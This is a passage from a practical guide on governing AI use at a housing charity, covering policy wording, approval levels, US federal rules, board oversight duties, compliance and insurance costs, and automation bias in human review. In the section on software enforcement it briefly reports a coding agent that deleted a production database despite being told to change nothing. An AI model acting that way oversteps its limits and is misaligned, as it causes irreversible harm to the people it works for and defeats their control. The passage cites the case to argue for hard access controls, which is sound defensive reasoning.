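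> If you put the wrong data into an AI tool, or send out something false that AI wrote, ring the head of operations the same day. Don't delete the conversation, because we need it to see what happened. We won't discipline you for an honest mistake that you report by the end of the next working day.

The drawback of this promise is that a careless employee can make several honest mistakes. Under the consequences clause, an honest mistake therefore leads to help or training, but repeated carelessness after training, concealing a mistake or deliberately looking up a neighbour's file leads to the normal disciplinary procedure. The wording "Breaches may result in disciplinary action" is legally safer for employers because it commits them to nothing, but it gives staff no reason to report mistakes.

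The policy also names its owner and a review date. Socitm leaves a gap for the council's "GenAI authority" and refers to that authority throughout the template, so a council that fills the gap with a committee meeting every two months will have a slow policy. The template asks for a review at least once a year, and sooner after significant changes to models, suppliers, data, uses or the law. Suppliers change models so often that the charity would be reviewing constantly if it took every new version as a trigger. It uses events that staff can recognise:

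> The head of operations owns this policy. The trustees will review it by 1 March 2028, or within a month of a new AI use, a relevant change in the law or an error that harms someone. The policy stays in force until they replace it.

On that date the trustees also reconsider the applicant ranking, so they need only one set of papers.

### What software can enforce

The charity can make breaches of some clauses impossible or at least difficult. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) classifies rules for AI applications by whether the rule is strict or fuzzy and whether the mechanism behind it is hard, meaning that it works the same way every time, or soft, meaning that it depends on a model's judgement. A bank limit is a hard control on a strict rule. "Don't flatter the user" is a fuzzy rule, and only soft controls exist for it.

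A strict rule is dangerous when only a soft control enforces it. Baracaldo, a researcher at IBM, calls one common form of this "Pretty Please" enforcement, in which a developer writes the rule into the model's instructions and hopes the model obeys. She describes a coding agent that deleted a production database after being clearly told to change nothing. An access control on the database could have prevented this. If the charity's supplier says that D "has been told" not to pay without approval, the trustees don't yet have the evidence they asked for.

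| Rule | Strict or fuzzy | Control | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| D pays at most €40,000 a day | Strict | Bank limit | The amount |
| Staff use only listed AI tools | Strict | Web filter on work devices | Which tools to list |
| No personal details in a personal account | Partly fuzzy | Filter for patterns such as Irish personal public service numbers | Whether a reader could identify someone without a number |
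| B passes on eviction questions | Partly fuzzy | List of words, plus a model that classifies questions | Whether the test results are good enough |
| Letters treat tenants fairly | Fuzzy | None that is dependable | Almost everything |

The third row shows the limit of pattern matching. A filter can catch a public service number every time, because it has seven digits followed by one or two letters, but it would miss "the woman in flat 3 whose son is in court on Tuesday".

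IBM has also published a format for writing rules that both lawyers and software can read. Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026), in *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*, use YAML, a plain-text format of labels and indented lists. Each rule states what a reply must not contain, what it may contain, how the system should respond and what exception it should raise, so that other software or a member of staff can deal with the breach. The charity's eviction rule for B might look like this:

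```
risk_group: housing_advice
risk_group_id: 1
description: Questions to the tenants' chatbot
policy_version: v1.0
risks:
  - risk: eviction_question
    risk_id: 1.1
    description: Questions about eviction, notices to leave or court dates
    reason_denial: NEEDS_HOUSING_OFFICER
    short_reply_type: ESCALATE_TO_HUMAN
    exception: EVICTION_EXCEPTION
    policy:
      reply_cannot_contain:
        - Any deadline
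        - Any opinion on whether a notice is valid
      reply_may_contain:
        - The housing team's phone number and opening hours
        - An offer of a call from a housing officer
```

A developer can use the file to generate test questions, train a model or give a second model the criteria for checking replies. The format makes the rule clearer but doesn't guarantee that it will be enforced. The second model still has to classify "my landlord wants me out by Friday" as a message about eviction, so the charity needs its 300 test questions.

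Baracaldo and colleagues tried the format on two small groups. In one, five people with legal, security or AI expertise debated draft rules for 102 risks, and a sixth with authority in the organisation approved or rejected them. They ended with 80 rules, partly because many drafts overlapped. In the other group, three legal experts wrote a new rule and copied the file into Word to edit it. The trial showed that lawyers could work with the format, but nine people are too few to show how well it would work elsewhere. The trial also did not measure how often a model followed the finished rules.

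Both groups mostly left the fields for the reply type and the exception empty. Baracaldo and colleagues think developers can easily add these later. That would be a mistake for the eviction rule, because the tenant mainly cares whether the chatbot refuses to answer or finds a person who will. The head of housing should fill in that line.

The same paper describes a tool that looks for conflicts, such as one rule permitting what another forbids. Ordinary policies need this check too. Socitm resolves conflicts by applying the stricter requirement. Suppose a forgotten clause in the charity's 2019 IT policy forbids uploading any of its documents to an outside website. Under Socitm's rule, that clause would prohibit the drafting assistant the trustees have just paid for. The head of operations should search the older policies for conflicts and amend them before the new policy takes effect.

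### One page or a long document

A short policy is easier to read and remember. At 240 words a minute, 400 employees would spend about 140 hours in total reading a 5,000-word policy, and about 11 hours reading a one-page policy of 400 words. Saving that time matters less than making rules easy to find months later, when a caseworker with a tenant on the phone might check a single page but won't search 17 sections.

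The argument for a long document is that some people need the detail. The finance team needs the seven rules for D, a buyer needs the contract terms, and a regulator investigating a breach will ask what the charity required and of whom. A page containing only "don't share confidential data" would help staff as little as the Victorian department's general rules did.

The charity can divide the material by reader. Page one is for everyone and contains the data table, the forbidden uses, the check on letters and the phone number for reporting mistakes. The remaining pages contain the clauses for owners, buyers and the finance team. Keeping both in one document with one version number keeps the summary consistent with the full text. If they conflict, staff may rely on page one until the head of operations corrects it, because that is the page the charity asked them to read.

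## Who approves the policy, who owns it and who checks it

The head of operations now has a draft policy, but it binds nobody until the trustees approve it. By signing, they accept the risk that remains after the controls are in place. If someone leaks tenants' records next year and it costs the organisation €60,000, the trustees will have known that such a loss was possible. They also give the head of operations authority to refuse a tool that a senior colleague wants, and give managers a basis for disciplining someone who conceals a mistake. Finally, they release funding up to the €150,000 cap they set for the first year.

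Signing for an unlawful use doesn't make it lawful, and tenants can still bring claims against the charity whoever signed. The signature also covers only the risks the trustees knew about. If nobody told them that the finance team reconciles the payment agent's account only once a week, they accepted a smaller risk than the one the charity is running.

### The approval paper and the minutes

The impact assessment required of US federal agencies is a usable model for the paper that goes to the trustees. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, usually known as M-25-21, Vought (2025), the director of the White House budget office, set rules for agencies' own use of AI. Before an agency starts a use that could significantly affect people's rights or safety, it must write an assessment that compares the expected benefit with the existing process, examines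 the data, and covers the effects of using the AI and of not using it. The assessment also sets out costs, savings and a schedule for reassessment. A reviewer who took no part in the development adds comments, which go to the official who accepts the risk and signs.

The charity's paper follows the same pattern on two pages. Its details, like the other new figures for the charity below, are assumptions.

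| Part | Paper for the trustees' meeting on 12 May 2027 |
|---|---|
| Decision sought | Approve the AI policy and the approval levels from 1 June 2027, and end the interim rules on that date |
| Options | Keep the interim rules, approve the whole policy, or approve it but hold back the payment agent (D) |
| Risks | The register's entries, with a total for each use and the evidence behind each number |
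| Costs | Spending within the €150,000 cap, and the staff hours each owner expects to need |
| Dissent | The data protection officer thinks a year is too long to keep chatbot conversations and recommends six months |
| Review date | 1 March 2028 |

The charity already has interim rules, so keeping them is a real option, although "no change" is often described as a disaster in such papers to make the proposal look better. The rule against personal accounts has been in force since December and cuts the original €67,200 expected loss from leaked tenant records by half. That €33,600 reduction isn't a benefit of the new policy, because the charity would keep it either way.

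The data protection officer should write her dissent in her own words. If the head of operations summarises it as "some concerns about retention", the trustees won't know that she proposed a specific alternative. They may still choose a year's retention, perhaps because tenants often complain late, but they should give their reason.

The minutes record the exact decision, the papers the trustees read, who declared a conflict of interest, the main questions and answers, and any conditions. They also name the person who must act on each condition and give a date. A transcript would be excessive, but "The AI policy was discussed and approved" would be useless to a regulator asking what the trustees knew about eviction errors.

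### Dividing the work

One person can hold several of the roles below in a small organisation, but some combinations cause trouble.

| Role | At the charity | Main task | What it should leave to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing body | Trustees | Set the risk appetite, approve the policy, accept the largest risks | Choosing products |
| Executive owner | Head of operations | Keep the policy and the AI list current, answer questions, grant exceptions | Judging the risks of their own tools |
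| Cross-functional committee | Heads of operations, housing, finance and personnel, the IT lead, the data protection officer and a caseworker | Compare requests and advise on them | Accepting risk as a group |
| Use case owner | For D, the head of finance | Run the use, operate its controls and report problems | Approving it alone |
| Risk and legal staff | Data protection officer, outside solicitor | Question the estimates and interpret the law | Deciding whether the benefit is worth the risk |
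| Internal audit | An outside firm that reports to the trustees | Test whether people follow the rules | Designing the controls it will test |

The committee advises and a named person accepts the risk, because if seven people approve something together, each can later say they relied on the other six. The committee includes a caseworker because managers may not know how staff use the tools. M-25-21 requires a wider range of members on the boards of large agencies, including people responsible for cybersecurity, budgets, law, privacy and civil rights, but it lets agencies use an existing body. The charity can do the same by adding AI to its monthly management meeting and inviting the extra members for that item.

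The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, describes a similar division in its Three Lines Model. In the first line, the people who deliver a service manage its risks. Specialists in the second line help them and challenge their judgement. Internal audit is the third line and gives the governing body an independent view of the other two. For D, finance officers approve the payments, the IT lead checks that the agent can't change bank details, and the auditor later picks 25 payments and checks that a named person approved each one. The institute lets managers combine the first two lines but insists that internal audit stay independent of management.

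The person who wants a tool usually knows the work best and has to supply much of the assessment. The head of finance knows what false invoices look like and how busy the team is on Fridays. But he wants D to cut the time spent on each invoice by a third, and he has little evidence for his estimate of a 0.5% annual chance of theft. He may sincerely believe such a low figure because he wants the agent. The IT lead should write down her own estimate before she sees his, and the paper should show both.

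The charity has already broken this principle. The head of operations owns the drafting assistant (A), owns the policy and, according to the risk register, accepts both of A's main risks. Someone else has to accept those risks, and the chief executive can do so. The data protection officer can't, because the GDPR bars her from duties that conflict with her role, and she would be advising on her own decision. US agencies have a similar problem, since M-25-21 makes each agency's chief AI officer responsible for both promoting AI and overseeing compliance with the memo's safeguards.

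Separate lines do not guarantee effective challenge. In 2013 the UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the three lines had given banks a misplaced sense of security. Responsibilities were blurred, and risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money. The data protection officer needs the right to take a disagreement straight to the trustees, so that the head of finance cannot use rank to overrule her.

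### A central committee, separate departments, or both

Suppose the charity receives 40 requests a year for new AI uses. If one committee decides them all and gets through three at each monthly meeting, it can handle 36, and the queue grows by four a year. Even without a queue, a request waits about two weeks on average for the next meeting, and another month if the committee has a question nobody there can answer. Some staff will go back to their personal accounts in the meantime.

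If each department decides for itself which AI tools to approve, staff get answers within days from people who understand the work. But housing might approve a transcription tool that personnel has rejected for its poor security, and nobody would know how much data the charity sends to any one supplier in total. Departments may also copy each other's approvals. The US Department of Homeland Security now instructs its staff to share AI models across the department. In *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026), Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, points out that the privacy analysis done for a model's first use may not fit its second.

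| Arrangement | Delay | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| Central committee | Weeks, or months once a queue forms | Staff avoid it, and members know little about the daily work |
| Departments decide | Days | Different answers about the same tool, and no view of the total risk |
| Mixture by level of risk | Days for small risks, weeks for large ones | Owners understate a risk to avoid the committee |

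The mixture suits the charity best. If 30 of the 40 requests are minor and the head of operations answers them within two working days, the committee has ten left, fewer than one a month. This works only if somebody other than the owner confirms which requests are minor. The US Department of Transportation has a specialist committee for a similar purpose. According to *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump*, an article on the government technology news site FedScoop, the committee's members advise the department's AI officer on whether a use could significantly affect people's rights or safety, and report to the department's AI governance board.

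### Approval levels for the four uses

The charity sets the level by the risk that remains after controls. If the columns put a use at different levels, the highest one applies.

| Level | Total expected loss a year | Largest single loss | Possible harm to people | Who accepts the risk | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to €2,000 | Up to €10,000 | Inconvenience | The use case owner, once someone else has confirmed the level | None of the four |
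| 2 | Up to €20,000 | Up to €100,000 | Minor and reversible | The chief executive, on the committee's advice | A |
| 3 | Over €20,000 | Up to €500,000 | Serious, but with tested controls | The trustees | B, D |
| 4 | Any one risk over €10,000 | Over €500,000 | An unchecked output could cost someone a home, a job or an entitlement | Nobody, until the controls or the risk appetite change | C |

Expected loss can't set the level alone. D's expected loss is €1,000 a year, which by itself would make it a Level 1 use and let the head of finance approve his own payment agent. D goes to the trustees because the possible loss is €200,000.

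The second column uses a total because the trustees' limit of €10,000 applies to each risk separately. A manager could get a €17,000 risk under that limit by describing it as two smaller ones. The drafting assistant's two main risks total €17,400, which the chief executive should know when he accepts them.

A can stay at Level 2 only with an extra control. The housing system must leave tenants who have fled a violent partner out of any list that staff can export. A leaked address would be a nuisance for most tenants, but it could endanger these. If the system can't leave them out, A belongs at Level 3.

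B stays at Level 3 even after the good test results, because an error about eviction could cause a tenant to lose their home. C is at Level 4 because it saves much time only if recruiters read just the top fifth of the ranking.

### How US agencies carried out M-25-21

The federal government has tried a mixed system on a much larger scale. M-25-21 tells agencies to let trained officials accept risk at the lowest appropriate level, and encourages them to choose officials who are accountable for the results. It sets central requirements only for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as rights, safety or access to services. Its deadlines run from 3 April 2025, when Vought signed it.

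| Task | Which agencies | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Name a chief AI officer | All | 2 June 2025 |
| Convene an AI governance board | About two dozen of the largest | 2 July 2025 |
| Publish an AI strategy | About two dozen of the largest | 30 September 2025 |
| Publish a compliance plan, or state that they use no AI | All | 30 September 2025, then every two years until 2036 |
| Update policies on IT, data, security and privacy | All | 29 December 2025 |
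| Write a generative AI policy | All | 29 December 2025 |
| Apply the safeguards to high-impact AI, or stop using it | All except the intelligence agencies | 3 April 2026 |

The main text says that agencies "must" do the other tasks but only that they "should" develop a generative AI policy. The closing list of actions includes the policy without making this distinction.

Shortly after the first public deadline, 30 September 2025, FedScoop could find only about 20 compliance plans and 14 strategies. It found neither document for nine of the largest agencies. A government shutdown had just begun, and two agencies mentioned it in their replies. FedScoop did not count generative AI policies.

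Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses among the more than 3,600 in agencies' 2025 inventories. Over 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies began publishing the inventories in January, before the April deadline, and some empty fields may represent tests that were run but not recorded. Even so, an undocumented test is of little use to someone who has to accept the risk.

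Some agencies did better by April. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs completed the compliance fields for its 90 high-impact uses in operation and withdrew four others. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's only high-impact use had proper safeguards, but the agency's inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. An approver who relied on the spokesperson's statement would not have known about the unfinished review.

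Homeland Security updated its inventory in July, three months late. FedScoop had reported in January that immigration officers were using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs, while the agency was still working on its impact assessment.

Agencies could also avoid the safeguards by reclassifying a use so that it no longer counted as higher-risk. Brookings matched over 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 32 had lost their higher-risk status and eight had gained it. More than half of the 32 lost it because officials decided that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier rules, argues in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that officials can more easily tell whether an AI system is part of a decision than whether it is the principal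 basis.

Agencies can also avoid the safeguards by running a tool as a pilot, because M-25-21 exempts pilots that are limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes a tool for reading licence plates that had been in operation since September 2025. The department moved it back to "pilot" without giving a reason and removed the entries on its safeguards. It also downgraded an identity tool for travellers without explanation. Some of these changes may be correct, but outsiders can't check them without knowing the reasons.

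In hiring, the safeguards that apply depend heavily on the definition. M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for screening job applicants. In August 2026, the federal personnel office advised agencies that AI which helps to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the result. The office wanted to help "overly cautious" agencies, according to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that agencies would not have to test such a tool or monitor its effects, even though its summaries and recommendations can strongly influence who gets a job. Under the office's advice, C would probably be exempt from the US safeguards if recruiters read every application, but the EU's draft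 guidelines would still treat it as high-risk.

M-25-21, which was still in use in autumn 2026, lets a chief AI officer waive a safeguard for a particular system. The waiver needs written reasons, yearly renewal, a report to the budget office within 30 days and a public summary. Homeland Security's new directive gives its chief AI officer unusually wide powers. The officer may waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses, as long as the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. Wilkinson quotes Bowman's objection that such waivers need no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices and have no expiry date. The charity's own exceptions, by contrast, always have an end date.

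The charity bases two rules on the federal experience. Anyone who moves a use to a lower level or calls it a trial must write down why, and the data protection officer can reverse the change. The trustees receive a list of all such changes twice a year, because ten downgrades from the same department are a concern even though each may look reasonable by itself.

### The duty of oversight in Delaware

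A board is still responsible after it approves a policy. The leading Delaware case is *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements after an investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. The court approved a modest settlement because the claim was weak, but held that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing important information to the board.

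*Aronson v. Lewis* dealt with how the law treats a board's decisions, and *Caremark* dealt with what the board should have known. The *Caremark* court called this kind of claim possibly the hardest in company law to win, because shareholders must show a sustained or systematic failure of oversight and, as *Stone v. Ritter* confirmed, bad faith.

Some claims do get past the first stage. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a case proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The company had managers responsible for food safety, but the board had no committee or regular process for it, and the minutes showed no regular discussion of it. Food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream. In 2021, the Court of Chancery let a similar claim over aircraft safety proceed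 against Boeing's directors, who then settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

Shareholders of the software company SolarWinds sued its directors after hackers used its product to reach thousands of customers. They alleged that the full board had heard nothing about cybersecurity for about two years. Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in 2022 because the board had assigned the subject to committees and poor oversight is not the same as bad faith. This is the case closest to most organisations' use of AI, and it suggests that a board is unlikely to be liable merely because an employee misused a chatbot. The risk is greater for an insurer that uses AI to reject claims or a hospital that uses it to read scans, because errors in their main work could break the law or injure people. Since 2023, Delaware has also applied the duty of oversight to officers within their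 own areas, which could include an executive in charge of AI.

Lawyers now commonly advise boards to identify the risks most central to the business, put them on the agenda regularly and make sure the minutes show it. For AI, directors can ask:

- Which of our AI uses could injure someone, break the law or stop our main work?
- Who reports to us on them, how often, and what must reach us the same day?
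- What has gone wrong since the last report, and how did we find out?
- Who outside the team has tested the controls, and what did they find?
- If we switched the system off tomorrow, how would we do the work?

The questions are useful in Ireland too, because the Charities Regulator expects trustees, under its governance code, to identify their charity's risks and decide how to manage them.

### COSO and existing risk management

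Many organisations already manage risk under a framework from COSO, a group of five American accounting and finance associations. The framework's 2017 edition covers governance and culture, strategy, performance, review, and communication. COSO applied the framework to AI in a 2021 paper with the accounting firm Deloitte. An organisation that already uses the framework doesn't need a second system for AI with its own risk-rating scale and committee.

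COSO also asks managers to look at risks together, not just one by one. Suppose the charity's general risk register already puts the expected loss from payment fraud at €9,500 a year, and D adds €1,000. Each figure is below the trustees' €10,000 limit, but the total is €10,500. If the charity kept AI risks in a separate register, nobody would add the two figures. The head of finance must either strengthen the ordinary fraud controls or ask the trustees to accept the excess.

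People can overlook AI risks in the existing system, because an entry called "IT risk" won't prompt anyone to ask whether a chatbot gives tenants false deadlines. The charity therefore marks each entry that involves AI, so that the committee can list them all.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for an AI management system, which means the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation controls its AI. An organisation that follows it must:

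- define which activities the system covers
- have top management approve an AI policy and assign responsibilities
- assess and treat AI risks, and assess the effects on people and society
- compare its controls with a list in the standard's annex, and justify any it leaves out
- make sure that staff are competent and keep the necessary records
- carry out internal audits and management reviews, and correct the faults they find.

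ISO writes the standard but does not issue certificates. An organisation that wants one hires a certification body, whose auditors examine documents, interview staff and sample records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. Since 2025, a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for the certification bodies.

The certificate shows that auditors found a working management system within the stated scope. It does not certify that any model is accurate or fair, and a supplier with an excellent system can still sell a chatbot that gets one answer in ten wrong. It also does not prove compliance with the EU AI Act or the GDPR. The scope may leave out the product on offer, for example if it covers only one of the supplier's offices.

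When a chatbot supplier offers the charity its certificate, the head of operations should ask for the scope, the expiry date, the name of the accredited certification body and the statement of which controls the supplier left out. She should still run the 300 eviction questions afterwards. The charity has little reason to seek its own certificate unless a funder or council demands one. But it can use the standard to check whether it has forgotten a task, such as arranging for someone independent to audit the head of operations.

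## What governance and human oversight cost

The trustees' cap of €150,000 covers licences, contracts and outside advice, which all arrive as bills. Most governance takes staff time instead. A caseworker spends a morning in training, a finance officer checks payments, and managers sit in a committee. A budget compiled from bills would omit these hours, which staff could otherwise spend on tenants.

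| Cost | What makes it grow | The charity's first-year assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Licences and usage charges | The number of users and how much text they process | €25 a month for each employee |
| Governance staff | The number of uses and requests | Half a post |
| Assessments | New or changed uses that affect people | 160 hours |
| Training | Headcount and staff turnover | Three hours for each employee |
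| Human checks | The volume of output and the share that people check | The largest invoices and some chatbot conversations |
| Audit | The number of controls an outsider tests | Part of the existing audit contract |
| Insurance | Claims, and any exclusions insurers add | No new premium before renewal |

### Licences and usage charges

Charges based on use are harder to budget for than a flat monthly licence, because suppliers count tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads or writes) and an agent that works for hours can use millions of them. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use* reported that some Microsoft employees were spending $10,000 to $28,000 a month on tokens. The median was $300, though that figure came from a very small share of the workforce.

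The software company Salesforce now handles such spending much like travel expenses. An internal memo, described in Business of GTM's *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (2026), sets monthly limits for sales, customer success and services staff:

| Role | Monthly limit |
|---|---|
| Technical sales | $1,000 |
| Technical customer success and services | $500 |
| Non-technical sales and marketing | $100 |

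An alert warns employees as they approach the limit. A second-line manager can approve up to 20% more. Spending up to three times the limit needs a justification based on the expected return, and anything above that needs approval from a senior executive and the finance department. According to the memo, even heavy users typically spend less than $100 a month, although some people had spent thousands. The memo also reports that a team that tried the limits was well under budget by the second month with no drop in output, but this is the judgement of the executive who set them. A spokesperson said that Salesforce has no companywide individual budgets and leaves the decision to team leaders. *Salesforce sets monthly AI spending limits by job role* (Kervin, 2026) confirms the range and the need for a business case above it.

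Other employers have set very different limits. Business of GTM cites reports that the bank JPMorgan caps some users of a coding tool at $2,000 a month and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase caps some staff at $500 to $5,000 a week. The research firm SemiAnalysis talked to more than 50 of its customers and found budgets from $250 to tens of thousands of dollars a month, with no agreed norm. According to SemiAnalysis, the limits followed a period earlier in the year when companies including Meta and Salesforce encouraged staff to use as many tokens as possible.

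*Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026) reports that some employees at the consultancy had spent as much as $1,000 a month on Claude before the company told them they could spend only $29. Accenture disputes that $29 was a firm limit. In a statement quoted in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026), it says the figure illustrated one part of how it funds the tool. Waterschoot reads the company's memo to mean that Accenture pays $29 centrally for each person and authorised projects pay for the rest. This makes a project manager compare the cost of heavy use with what the project gets from it.

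The charity has no developers, so a flat licence suits nearly everyone. It should still keep usage charges switched off unless the head of operations approves them. If five employees each ran up €1,000 a month in usage charges, the charity would pay €60,000 a year, half the price of licences for all 400 employees.

### Governance staff

The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* from IAPP, the professional body for privacy and AI governance specialists, found that 77% of organisations were working on AI governance, as were more than 85% of those that used AI. "Working on" may mean a department of twenty or a single lawyer, so the percentages don't help an organisation decide how many people to hire.

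Privacy teams are a rough comparison, since they often handle AI governance too. ISACA, an association for IT audit and security professionals, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for its *State of Privacy 2026* report and found a median privacy staff of five, down from eight a year earlier. Organisations with no privacy specialist are unlikely to be represented in the survey, so five is too high a norm for a charity of 400. Because privacy teams have shrunk, an employer that hands AI governance to its own team may be giving new work to fewer people.

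The charity assumes that half a post costs €40,000 a year, including the employer's contributions. The postholder keeps the inventory, prepares papers for the committee and follows up unanswered questions with suppliers. The charity can check market rates in IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, which covers AI governance pay for the first time, or in the recruiter Barclay Simpson's (2026) survey of pay in data privacy and AI governance. IAPP's respondents, about 1,600 people, come from more than 60 countries, so the charity needs figures for Ireland and for employers with pay similar to charities'.

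### Official estimates of compliance costs

Organisations have no widely usable official figure for the cost of complying with the EU AI Act. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports that the European Commission puts the extra cost at €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. Mills names no Commission document as the source, and the range differs from the one in the Commission's explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal for the Act. There, the Commission estimated that suppliers would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to comply for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and perhaps another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. It estimated that users would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

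The higher range is a poor basis for a budget until someone identifies its source. It would not fit the applicant ranking (C) anyway. Mills says the range covers systems already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules, and that other systems cost more. Recruitment software is not subject to such rules, and much of the work involved, such as technical documentation, is the provider's responsibility.

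The 2021 estimate for users is closer to the charity's position, and it strengthens the case against C. C could save at most 120 hours a year, worth €4,200 at €35 an hour, which is less than even the low end of the Commission's estimate for oversight. The estimate is old and covers many kinds of system, but C would save money only if the charity's oversight cost a fraction of it.

Official totals also depend on who has to comply. In 2025, California's privacy agency narrowed its draft rules on automated decisions, part of a package that also requires risk assessments. The news site CalMatters reported that the agency's estimate of the first-year cost to businesses fell from $834 million to $143 million, and that staff expected 90% of the businesses originally covered to no longer have to comply. If these figures are right, the average cost per covered business rose by about 70% even though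 the total fell. An employer can't work out the cost of its own assessment from such a total.

### Insurance against AI losses

Insurers might cover some of the loss from an AI error, but they have begun to prepare exclusions. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional forms that exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages their property. According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big I, the forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses.

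This wording would clearly cover the drafting assistant (A) and the chatbot (B), and probably a payment agent (D) built on a language model. C is harder to place because it produces a ranked list, which an insurer could call a "response" and the charity could call a calculation.

Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that insurers had filed more such exclusions with regulators by July 2026, but that nobody yet knew how many insurers would use them. A specialist it interviewed expected rapid adoption in most types of policy. An exclusion in one policy may leave others unaffected. The law firm Jones Day (2026) explains that cyber insurance may cover privacy losses, and that cyber or property insurance may cover lost business when an AI system fails.

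Irish insurers write their own terms, so the charity can't infer its cover from American forms. The head of finance should put a few questions to the broker before renewal:

- Does any of our policies exclude AI, and how does it define the term?
- If a tenant loses a home because of a false answer from the chatbot, which policy pays?
- If an attacker steals money through the agent, does it matter that a finance officer approved the payment?
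- Which controls must we keep in place for the cover to apply?

The last answer may affect the budget, because requiring two approvers for every payment, if the insurer insists on it, would add staff time. The trustees should also keep comparing risks with their limits as if the charity were uninsured. A payout would not give a tenant her home back, and the charity might discover an exclusion only when it claims.

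### Four forms of human oversight

Human checks are the cost that varies most, because the charity chooses both how much to check and when.

| Form | Example at the charity | What it does well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | A finance officer approves each payment | Stops a mistake before it does harm | Slows the work, and people approve without looking |
| Review afterwards | Staff read every chatbot conversation within a week | Finds mistakes without delaying an answer | The tenant may already have acted on a wrong answer |
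| Sampling | Staff read one conversation in five | Measures the error rate cheaply | Misses most individual mistakes |
| Alarms | The system flags a bill ten times a supplier's usual amount | Directs attention to unusual cases | Misses anything nobody thought to describe |

Random sampling works badly for rare, serious errors. Suppose that in six months the chatbot answers three eviction questions it should have passed to a person. If staff read one conversation in five at random, they have only a 49% chance of seeing any of the three (1 − 0.8³). It would work better to flag every conversation containing words such as "court" or "notice" and have staff read them all.

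Alarms can also save a lot of checking. Suppose they flag 600 of the year's 12,000 invoices, including half of the 60 wrong ones. A finance officer who checks only the flagged invoices will find a mistake in one of every 20, compared with one in 200 across all the invoices. But the charity won't know whether its alarms are that good until it has a record of mistakes to test them on.

### Why reviewers miss errors

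People who check a system that is nearly always right soon stop expecting to find errors. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers in a flight simulation monitored an automated engine system while doing two other tasks. They detected about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. Volunteers who only monitored the engine system caught almost every failure.

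People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even without automation. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find tools among other objects on a screen. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The wrong invoices that the charity's finance officers look for are rarer still, at one in 200.

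Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even specialists doing their everyday work, though expertise offers some protection. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess breast scans alongside a suggestion that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, both inexperienced and very experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were correct in 20% of cases and the very experienced in 46%.

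None of these experiments involved invoices. An officer comparing two amounts has an easier job than a radiologist, and people may care more about a real check than a laboratory task. The experiments still give the charity reason to set aside separate time for checks, send reviewers the cases most likely to be wrong, and plant cases with deliberate errors. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into scans of real luggage. Planted cases test the reviewers and make errors less rare.

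A caseworker who sees the AI's answer first may look for reasons to agree with it. For a decision about a person, she can write down her own view before she opens the AI's. This takes longer, so the charity should keep it for cases where a wrong decision could do serious harm.

### Utah's staged prescribing pilots

Organisations usually want to check less as they gain confidence in a system. A pilot in Utah shows one way to set in advance the conditions for checking less. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised its AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages of review.

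| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | Four weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The AI prescribes, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
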